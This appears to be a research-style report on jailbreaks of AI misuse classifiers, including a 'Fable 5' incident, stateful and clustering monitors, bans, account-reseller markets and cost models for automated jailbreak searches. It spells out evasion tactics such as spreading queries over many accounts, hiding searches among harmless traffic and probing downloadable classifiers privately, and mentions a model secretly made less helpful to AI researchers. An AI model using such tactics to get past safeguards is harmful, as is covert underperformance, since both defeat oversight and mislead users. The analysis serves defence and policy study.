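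Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code can be nearly the same as a test script, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. Moussouris's argument depends on this overlap. She thinks the requests worked because they were defensive, and that Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at fixing software.

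Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported output gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, because results on code with known or planted flaws don't show what the same phrasing would have produced on code with undiscovered flaws.

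The government was worried about what else the model could do. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to match the reported output was little reassurance, since a way past Fable 5's safeguards might give access to abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the gap or pausing access. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that concern about unauthorised Chinese access also played a part.

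Officials may also have had evidence that Moussouris hadn't seen, since several companies had called them. But the order gave no details of the threat, so outsiders couldn't check. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns.

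The experts' main complaint was that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in one version of Firefox. Swire added that banks and other essential services abroad also need such tools, because American companies depend on those services and attackers can enter through a weaker foreign partner.

### The repair and its price

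While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the occasional answer that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The larger limitation is that the 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle the same request disguised differently.

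Anthropic also reported that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the government's testers did not consider the original safeguards weak.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She expected that most organisations that need AI's help would never qualify for Mythos 5 and would have to use the weaker model whenever Fable 5 blocked them.

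Defenders probably lost little on the kind of work in Amazon's report, because the weaker model that takes over, Opus 4.8, had found the same flaws in Anthropic's comparison. For the same reason, the repair did little to keep this help from attackers. Defenders lose more when the classifier wrongly blocks a task that Fable 5 could do but Opus 4.8 couldn't.

Users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request and passes it to Opus 4.8. Attackers see the notice too, and Moussouris said that the presence or absence of a denial probably leaks information in itself.

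Anthropic had tried hiding its verdicts for another kind of request. At launch, it deliberately made Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop advanced language models and didn't tell them. After what Willison (2026) called a "huge outcry" in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible within two days of the release. A hidden downgrade makes probing harder, but honest users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or a safeguard intervened. They are also unlikely to report false positives, and the developer needs those reports to improve the classifier.

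### Two scales for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed method for judging how serious a jailbreak was. CNAS proposed a method on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and Anthropic proposed another four days later. Each method uses four criteria, and three of the four largely match.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it provides? | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks |
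| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Not a separate criterion |
| Does it work in long conversations and many-step tasks? | Not a separate criterion | Depth |

Jailbreaks differ in depth, from those that yield a single answer to those that let the model carry out a whole attack. Only Anthropic's scale gives separate weight to the skill and the number of retries an attacker needs.

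Anthropic's fuller draft, published after Fable 5 returned, adds up the four scores to give one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain counts for more than the other criteria, because a score of zero on it ends the calculation at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

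If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique's capability gain was zero as well, and the calculation would put it at CJS-0 no matter how easy it was to repeat. CNAS's criteria have no such cut-off, so an official using them would also consider that the technique was simple and that descriptions of it were soon public. But CNAS doesn't assign numbers or weights to its criteria, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about the response.

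The proposals also differ on who should assess jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and plans to use it to decide how to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Anthropic made that comparison itself in June, but officials might have found it more convincing if it had come from a government laboratory.

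### How Anthropic guards later versions

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic invited researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released on 1 September, says the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest of five levels. This doesn't rule out a jailbreak of high severity.

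Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for flaws, but it still blocks searches of compiled programs because attackers are more likely to be working without the source. It therefore permits the security review that Fable 5 had refused to do for Amazon's researchers less than three months earlier. This change supports Moussouris's view that the review was ordinary work. It also fits Anthropic's rule that a search becomes more acceptable as other models become able to do it.

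The number of blocks also fell. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a further drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks for Fable 5.2, released in November. If both cybersecurity reductions applied to the same user, about 16 of every 100 original blocks would remain.

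A classifier can block less because it has become more accurate or because its rules have become more permissive. Fable 5.1's rules became more permissive for source code. By Anthropic's own assessment, Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, while a newer model, Opus 5, answers the blocked biology requests.

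Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after responding, which is too late to block the answer, and give it a priority score for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier can also make mistakes, so the check may catch a lower share of all harmful conversations. Among a million harmless conversations, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false flags, far too many for people to read without ranking them. The check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so an attacker who gets an answer from Fable 5 can't assume that the request went unnoticed.

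## Watching a series of queries instead of each one alone

A classifier that judges each request separately can't tell someone's first attempt to find a gap in detection from their ten-thousandth. But the searcher has to send many similar inputs, and a defender who keeps a record of requests can notice the pattern. Trend Micro could see such a pattern in Scan4You's address checks, which kept arriving from the same computers in Latvia.

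Weak evidence can add up quickly over a series of queries. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is searching for a gap in the detector, and that such a user is three times as likely as anyone else to send an input that closely resembles the previous one. One such input raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is too low to justify any action. After ten in a row, the probability is about 86%. This figure is too high because the calculation treats each input as independent evidence, and an honest user who spends the afternoon editing one picture will also send ten similar inputs in a row.

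*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) defines the two approaches formally. A stateless classifier computes its verdict C(x) from the present input x alone, where 1 means "block" and 0 means "allow". A stateful classifier computes C(x, S), where S is a record of earlier inputs. S starts empty, and after each input the defender updates it to U(S, x), where U is some update rule. The defender chooses what S contains. It could be every request that anyone has sent, or just the number of blocked requests per account, so a rule that bans an account after five blocks is a simple form of stateful detection.

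### Runs of similar pictures

Researchers first built such detectors for image classifiers. An attacker takes a picture of a dog, for example, and looks for a change that is too small to matter to a person but makes the classifier label the picture a ship. If the service returns only a label, the attacker has to try thousands of slightly different versions of the picture.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a history of each user's queries. A small neural network converts every picture into 256 numbers, which are similar for pictures that look alike to a person, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in that user's history and calculates their average distance from it. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm,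 and the service can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of an ordinary collection of pictures, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

Two published attacks always succeeded in tests, but one set off 288 alarms on the way and the other 6,377. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs that many accounts to alter one picture. At $5 for a new phone number for each account, the cheaper attack would cost $1,440.

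The detector raised alarms almost as often as its rules allow. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies it against people who trick a model into doing other work for free. The paper explains that the detector must have 50 stored queries before it can assess the next one, and that it clears its history after each alarm. It can therefore raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. The two attacks took about 14,700 and 325,200 queries, almost exactly 51 per alarm.

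Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to avoid their own detector. The most effective one succeeded 76% of the time and still needed about 97 accounts on average. A patient attacker with one account could instead wait for the history to expire. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, 97 waits would take more than a year. Storing the queries would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month. An attacker whose account is closed also learns that something in the last few queries led to detection, so Chen and colleagues suggested delaying the ban. In one version, the delay lets an attacker make up to 10% more queries per account.

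The detector can't catch an attacker who works out the altered picture on their own model and sends it once, just as an antivirus vendor can't see tests run on a disconnected computer. It also doesn't protect against someone who will accept any mistake by the classifier. The classifier in the experiment was wrong about 8% of the time, so such a person could expect a mistake after sending about 13 ordinary pictures.

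A per-user history also starts from nothing whenever the attacker opens a new account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared each picture with those of all users. It reduced a picture to a set of short codes that stayed mostly the same when the picture changed slightly, and rejected any query that shared too many codes with an earlier one. It usually recognised an attack within two to six queries. For most attacks it caught more than 90% of the queries, against less than 2% for the 2019 detector. Attackers who carried on after their first rejection never succeeded.

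Li and colleagues assumed that honest users rarely send nearly identical pictures, but that depends on the service. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a detector of this kind may flag a series of stills from a security camera.

### What a detector gives up to catch more

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, calculated how much detection a defender can get for a given rate of false positives. Their simplest model describes each picture by features, such as brightness, and divides the range of each feature into boxes of width 1. The detector flags a picture that lands in the same box as an earlier one. With a single feature, the limit is

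α_det ≤ 1 − q(1 − α_fp), where q = 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β).

α_det is the share of the attacker's altered pictures that the detector catches. The false-positive rate α_fp is the chance that an honest user's picture falls outside its own box, where it may collide with somebody else's. β is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the random amounts by which the attacker alters a picture. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so q is the chance that an alteration moves a picture from the middle of its box to another box.

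If β is 0.5, for example, then 0.5/β is 1, Φ(1) is 0.841 and q is 0.317. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 1 − 0.317 × 0.99, or 68.6%, of the altered pictures.

| Typical size of the alterations (β) | Most the detector can catch at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.9% | 44.5% |

In this model, a defender who accepts ten times as many false positives gains less than six percentage points, while the size of the alterations makes a far larger difference. Hooda and colleagues found that larger alterations also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because they give a poorer indication of which way to change the picture next.

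(For *d* features, the published formula has q^*d* in place of q. But a picture changes boxes as soon as one feature does, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)^*d*. The published limit is therefore still valid but much too generous. With ten features, β = 0.25 and 1% false positives, the detector can catch at most about 63%.)

Real detectors use a similarity threshold instead of boxes. Hooda and colleagues derived a more general limit for them, which also depends on how evenly the detector measures similarity and how much honest queries differ. When honest queries are more alike, a detector can catch fewer attacks at the same false-positive rate. Tests of two published detectors, mostly on a million pictures at a time, confirmed that catching more attacks always meant flagging more honest queries.

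Attackers could also adapt to the detectors that researchers had published, as *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported.

### Why text is harder

Honest users of a language model often send similar requests. Thousands of students may ask about the same homework problem in one evening, and a programmer may resend a request with small changes until the code works. A detector for text therefore can't treat similarity as evidence of an attack the way Blacklight did with pictures. It has to judge what the similar requests are for.

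Two requests can also have the same meaning without sharing a word, so the defender has to compare meanings. The usual tool is an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Comparing these lists is less reliable than comparing pixels.

An attacker can also spread the requests over many accounts, so the record has to cover everybody's traffic. Comparing each new request with millions of old ones would take too long. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) avoided this by sorting requests into clusters as they arrived and comparing each new one only with the average of each cluster. A language model reads the related conversations together only if a cluster looks suspicious, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

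Brown and colleagues built their monitor to catch hackers who split one attack into harmless-looking tasks for different accounts. They hid simulated attacks like this in ordinary conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Attacks caught by the clustering monitor | Attacks caught by a monitor that reads one conversation at a time |
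|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87%, refusing 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations | 75%, refusing 2.7% |
| 100 | 66%, refusing 1.5% | 55%, refusing 1.5% |

In the second row, the clustering monitor refused about three harmless conversations for every two that belonged to an attack. On a real service, where attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, the ratio would be far worse.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user accounts. The monitor also caught people trying ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. These people reused variants of the same attempt after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

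### The clustering monitor of November 2026

Sabolić and colleagues adapted this monitor in November 2026 to see whether it could stop automated searches for a jailbreak. In their version, one language model evaluates each request alone, as a stateless classifier would. An embedding model also assigns the request to the most similar cluster, or to a new one if no cluster is similar enough. When a cluster contains five different requests, a second language model checks whether they look like an attack as a group. If they do, the monitor permanently blocks the cluster, including any later request assigned to it.

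If the second model finds nothing wrong, it reviews the cluster again each time the cluster slightly more than doubles, at 11 requests, then 23, then 47. A cluster of 1,000 requests needs only eight reviews, so the defender could use a larger and slower model for this step.

The researchers ran two attacks on 35 harmful requests. Neither attack was designed with such a monitor in mind. One was AISI's search from February 2026, which used up to 250,000 queries per request. The other was PAIR, in which a language model rewrites its attempt after each refusal, up to 9,600 times.

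| Attack | Success against the stateless classifier | Success against the clustering monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's search | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |

PAIR still succeeded on three of the 35 requests. The monitor stopped most attempts because, once it had blocked the relevant clusters, the attacker's program received the same answer to everything it sent and could no longer get the information it needed.

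Attackers who adapted to the design defeated it in up to 100% of cases.

The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times the stateless classifier's 0.35%. Anthropic's classifiers with the probe flagged 0.05% of real traffic in late 2025. If the monitor's blocks were spread evenly across users, someone who sent 20 requests a day would have about an even chance of at least one block on any given day. The blocks would probably affect mostly people interested in particular subjects, because a blocked cluster stays blocked for everyone, including people who only asked a similar question. Sabolić and colleagues did not try to reduce the rate of false blocks, and the public chat collections they used may differ from a company's real traffic.

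Other choices make the results hard to apply to a deployed system. The runs that measured success contained no harmless traffic, although Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as such traffic grew. The monitor used two general-purpose language models following written instructions, whereas companies train classifiers for the task. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemistry or biology, the subjects that companies defend most heavily. The study also counted an attack as successful when the request got through, without checking whether a model would have given a useful answer.

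### What the study left out

The largest omission is account information. Sabolić and colleagues assumed that the defender sees only a stream of text and doesn't know who sent what. This assumption is sensible for testing how much clustering can do alone, and cautious because attackers do open many accounts. But a real company also knows how old an account is, how its owner paid and how often the classifier has blocked it.

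Even imperfect account information can make a long search expensive. If the company closed each account after about 100 queries of a search, AISI's search of Anthropic's classifier, which took some 660,000 queries, would need about 6,600 accounts. These would cost $660 at ten cents each, twice as much as the queries, or $33,000 at $5 each. Needing that many accounts would not by itself stop a well-organised group, since Anthropic has attributed some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three competitors.

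*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore suggests that companies make throwaway identities harder to obtain, for instance by verifying identity or payment. It adds that opening accounts and switching between them may itself create a pattern the company can detect. Verification would burden honest users, some of whom have good reasons not to identify themselves.

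Sun, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that better analysis of requests can't make up for not knowing which accounts belong to the same person. They studied harmful tasks split into parts that honest people also ask for. If three accounts each request one part, the company's records look the same whether the accounts belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. They tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each defence to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or refused more than that. They conclude that a company needs something beyond the text of the requests, such as a reliable way to link accounts, a cost for each new identity or control over how people use the answers.

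This conclusion applies less strictly to a search for a jailbreak, because its queries resemble each other and some are openly harmful. Clustering can therefore link them, although it can't link three unrelated, innocent questions.

### Flags, bans and review after the fact

AI companies do use account information, though they publish little about how. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, the first model the company rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. The model's refusals and the classifiers act immediately, and OpenAI also looks for misuse afterwards and disrupts it. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring uses more context. OpenAI had also improved the safeguards' ability to consider several conversations together. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt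 legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

A stricter limit for suspicious accounts is a form of C(x, S), in which the same request can get different verdicts depending on who sends it. This makes probing less informative, because what an attacker learns on a flagged account may not hold on a new one. But an honest user whom the company has wrongly flagged will also get more refusals, possibly without knowing why.

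OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals mainly with threats of violence, describes how the company handles flags. A reviewer considers the context, because an automated system may miss a user's intent. The reviewer may then dismiss the flag or pass the case on for closer human review. If OpenAI finds an offence that warrants a ban, it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

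Reviewing queries after they have been answered can still interrupt a search. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take more than a week, so a reviewer who needs a day could stop the search before it finished. An attacker using 100 accounts in parallel would finish in under two hours, and the reviewer would then have to find and repair the gap before anyone used it much.

Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms, and signing up from an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It can also warn or suspend users instead of banning them. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic published the same kinds of figures for the second half of 2025.

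| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |

The number of bans grew almost eightfold. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to nearly 11%. This suggests Anthropic was making more mistakes or had become more willing to admit them. Successful appeals amount to only 0.4% of the bans in 2026. The true share of wrongful bans is probably higher, since many people who lose an account open another or go to a competitor instead of appealing.

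Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason. Most of the 11.4 million bans may have been of spammers or people in unsupported countries, so the total doesn't show how many searches for a jailbreak the company interrupted, or how far those searches had got.

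## How far the antivirus record applies to AI classifiers

The antivirus record suggests that people who can query a detector often enough will eventually find something it misses. Applying this to the misuse classifiers that guard AI models requires five assumptions: the detector stays the same during the search, each query takes little money or effort, the defender can't link the queries to one person, verdicts are immediate and reliable, and the attacker can reuse whatever gets through. If one of these assumptions is false, an attack may still be possible, but it is harder.

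| Premise | Antivirus engine on the attacker's computer | Classifier on an AI company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| The detector stays the same | Yes, until the attacker installs an update | Only until the company changes it |
| Queries are cheap | Yes | Yes |
| The defender can't link queries | Yes, because the vendor never receives them | Only if the attacker has many accounts |
| Verdicts are immediate and reliable | Yes for scans, less so for running programs | Immediate, but an unblocked answer may be useless |
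| A success can be reused | Until vendors get a copy and recognise it | Until the company notices, and every use passes through its servers |

### A detector that the company can change

An AI company can replace its classifier for all users at once, without telling them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. At one query per second, AISI's automated search of 660,000 queries would span about eight versions of a classifier retrained daily. To finish between two updates, an attacker would have to send nearly eight queries per second.

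Real repairs may be slower. Anthropic trained the new classifier for Fable 5 during the nearly three weeks the model was offline. A repair also may not last. AISI describes its search as a general method that a developer can't simply patch, and if the repaired classifier is no stronger overall, the attacker can run the search again for another $330.

Malware authors can still test in private, but some now depend on a hosted AI service to rebuild malware that has been detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rebuilt the malware until it was undetected. The agents repeated the old cycle of repackaging and testing with little need for a person. Because the group used Claude for the rebuilding, Anthropic could see the activity and disrupt it,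 but by then the group had targeted more than 20 organisations.

### The cost of a query and the cost of a search

AISI's queries cost about as much as Scan4You's bulk scans, but the prices of whole searches differ much more. The first two rows of the table apply Scan4You's bulk price to the earlier worked example with 35 engines.

| Search | Cost per query | Queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, seeing each engine's verdict | $0.0003 | 10 | $0.003 |
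| Malware, seeing only "passed all" or "failed" | $0.0003 | 2,500 | $0.75 |
| AISI against OpenAI's classifier | $0.00026 | 800,000 | $210 |
| AISI against Anthropic's classifier | $0.0005 | 660,000 | $330 |

The malware rows use invented detection rates and leave out the crypter. At HeartCrypt's price of $20 per file, $330 would have paid for 16 disguised files. Excluding development costs, $330 is not much for a jailbreak that works on many different questions.

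### What bans add to the price

AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, so its $330 excludes the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be the largest expense. Suppose that the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, that the company bans an account after ten flags, and that a new account costs $5. All three inputs are invented. The attacker then triggers 330,000 flags and needs 33,000 accounts, which cost $165,000, or 500 times as much as the queries.

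| Change to the invented inputs | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Multiple of $330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | $165,000 | 500 |
| 10% of queries flagged | 6,600 | $33,000 | 100 |
| Ban after 100 flags | 3,300 | $16,500 | 50 |
| Accounts cost 10 cents | 33,000 | $3,300 | 10 |
| Accounts cost $30 | 33,000 | $990,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% flagged, ban after 100 flags, 10 cents | 660 | $66 | 0.2 |

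So bans could make the search prohibitively expensive or hardly affect it. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. That person could afford three of these six searches.

An attacker who lowers the share of flagged queries learns less from each query on average. When a classifier flags only 10% of queries, an average answer carries about 47% as much information as it would if half were flagged. If the search slows down in proportion, it needs 1.4 million queries and about 14,000 accounts, which cost $70,000 at $5 each. This is less than half the original $165,000, so a patient attacker would still save money by triggering fewer flags.

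The company would have to charge everyone 25 cents per query to make the search equally expensive through prices alone. Bans mostly affect people who trigger flags, but a simple limit of ten flags would also ban honest customers who send many requests. Anthropic's classifier with the probe flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Even if all those flags were false, someone who sent 50 requests a day would take more than a year to collect ten. A business whose software sent 20,000 requests a day would collect ten every day.

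The company could instead ban accounts on which the classifier flags more than, say, 1% of requests. The attacker could then hide the search among harmless requests. To keep 330,000 flags below 1% of the total, they would need more than 33 million requests, which would cost about $16,500 at AISI's price per query. An attacker who resells access could hide the search among their customers' harmless requests, which the customers pay for.

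Companies can use tests to estimate how much a ban slows an attacker. Clymer and colleagues suggest that one team of testers look for jailbreaks on accounts that stay open, while a second team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The developer then adds that time to the first team's results for each ban the team would have received. Experts have to adjust the estimate for methods the testers can't legally use, such as paying with stolen cards.

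### Where the accounts come from

A large market already supplies accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but "transfer stations" forward Chinese customers' requests through accounts abroad, often for a tenth of the official price. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described in 2026 how they work. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit. Others split one subscription among several people or resell someone's unused allowance.

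Lenhard (2026), *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found that token resellers buy from "account pools", which combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and switch to another when a company flags one. One seller offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about 2 cents on the dollar. Dekker (2026), *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, found free software that creates accounts automatically and a seller charging 6 cents on the dollar. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other models.

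These are mostly prices for using a model, and they don't show what an account costs if the buyer expects to lose it after 20 queries. The login-security company Okta found a seller asking $40 for an account at an AI video service in 2026, but the seller had a history of cheating customers. So the $5 in the calculation is still a guess.

AI companies' reports on competitors that copy their models better show how many accounts a well-funded group can get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. In its September report, Anthropic attributed larger campaigns to several Chinese companies. Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts.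 Zhipu ran about 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, an average of about 2,800 each.

A search that needed 33,000 accounts would use more than any of these networks had. It would also lose them much faster, after 20 queries each instead of thousands, because a search for a jailbreak keeps triggering the classifier, while requests meant to copy a model often look harmless individually. The copying campaigns are therefore good evidence that attackers can get thousands of fake accounts, but weaker evidence that they could replace them as fast as such a search would require.

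An attacker could buy queries from a reseller at a fraction of the official price, without owning any accounts. But the reseller would lose an account every 20 queries, and the lost accounts would soon cost it more than the customer paid. Resellers therefore have reason to refuse such a customer or charge extra.

Large pools of accounts also leave traces that link the accounts to each other. Anthropic connected accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised activity and technical details of the requests. It says it now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one by one. Identifying one organisation could let it close thousands of accounts, including many that had triggered no flags. But the advantage may not last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a reseller that served life-science researchers, and the operator was back within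 days.

Some attackers use other people's accounts. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such an account has a history of legitimate use and a real customer's payment details, so it may look less suspicious than a new one. Banning it also interrupts the victim's work.

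### Verdicts and what they are worth

Testing a jailbreak through a reseller can give unreliable results because the customer can't check which model answered. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official service scored about 84%. A customer of such a reseller might be testing another company's safeguards, and would find out only when the jailbreak failed on the real model.

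Even with direct access, getting past the classifier doesn't guarantee a useful answer. With the jailbreak that AISI found for Anthropic's classifier, answers to a set of harmful questions scored an average of only 25.5%, based on how many specific technical details they contained. Better ways of asking raised the average to 68%. A malware author can check on their own computer whether a disguised program still steals passwords, but someone who can't judge a scientific answer can't tell whether theirs would score 25% or 68%.

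AI services also have several layers, which should help the defender because the attacker has to get past them all. However, AISI could work on each layer separately. It stopped the main model from refusing with a simple jailbreak found by a person, and used the automated search only on the classifier, because the main model was much easier to get past. Separate verdicts make a search much less work, as in the example with 35 engines. A company might therefore benefit from making a refusal from the model look the same as a block from the classifier, though honest users would find it harder to tell what went wrong.

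### How long a success lasts

An unnamed AI company tested and then launched attacks on Claude using the same method as malware authors. According to Anthropic, the company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's internal reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Its target was Anthropic's protection against copying rather than a classifier for weapons or hacking.

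AISI's jailbreaks also worked on questions that were not used in the search. An attacker can therefore run one search and use the resulting jailbreak for many questions, or sell it to others. But each use sends the jailbreak to the company again, whether or not the classifier flags it, so the company has many chances to notice a widely used jailbreak in later reviews. Malware, by contrast, can run on a victim's computer for months without its file reaching a vendor.

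### Many antivirus products, one AI company

A criminal who wants to infect many computers has to get past the antivirus product each victim uses, whereas someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI has to succeed with only one company and can choose which. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past each of four detectors, the chance of getting past all four is 0.01%, while the chance of getting past at least one is 34%.

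AI companies' defences also differ a lot. Davies said in 2025 that AISI took about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others'. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking abilities because the safeguards interfered, then switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, which Zhipu employees thought had weaker safeguards. An attacker can't switch if only one company's model has the ability they need. This gives the companies with the most capable models the most reason to invest in classifiers, but their work protects the public only until a competitor catches up.

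Users can also switch to models they run themselves. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard, are free to download. Anyone with a copy can test prompts on it in private for as long as they like, just as malware authors do with an antivirus engine. They could then send only a few finished attempts to a hosted service. How often this works depends on how similar the two classifiers are, which the attacker can't know beforehand.

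### When a few answers are enough

Antivirus vendors often learn about new malware from its first victims and then protect everyone else. This would be a poor plan for a classifier that guards against biological weapons, because a single attack could be a catastrophe. But an AI model's answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, which may take weeks or months of work and could give the AI company time to respond.

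Clymer and colleagues express this as an equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of dangerous requests an attacker has had answered, *Q* is the number they could have answered per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the total time they spend evading the safeguards. p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively. For example, 60 requests at three per day take 20 days. If evasion adds half a day per request, the same work takes 50 days, so the attacker's chance of success after 50 days is what it would have been after 20 days without safeguards. The safeguards reduce the danger only if some attackers give up during the extra 30 days.

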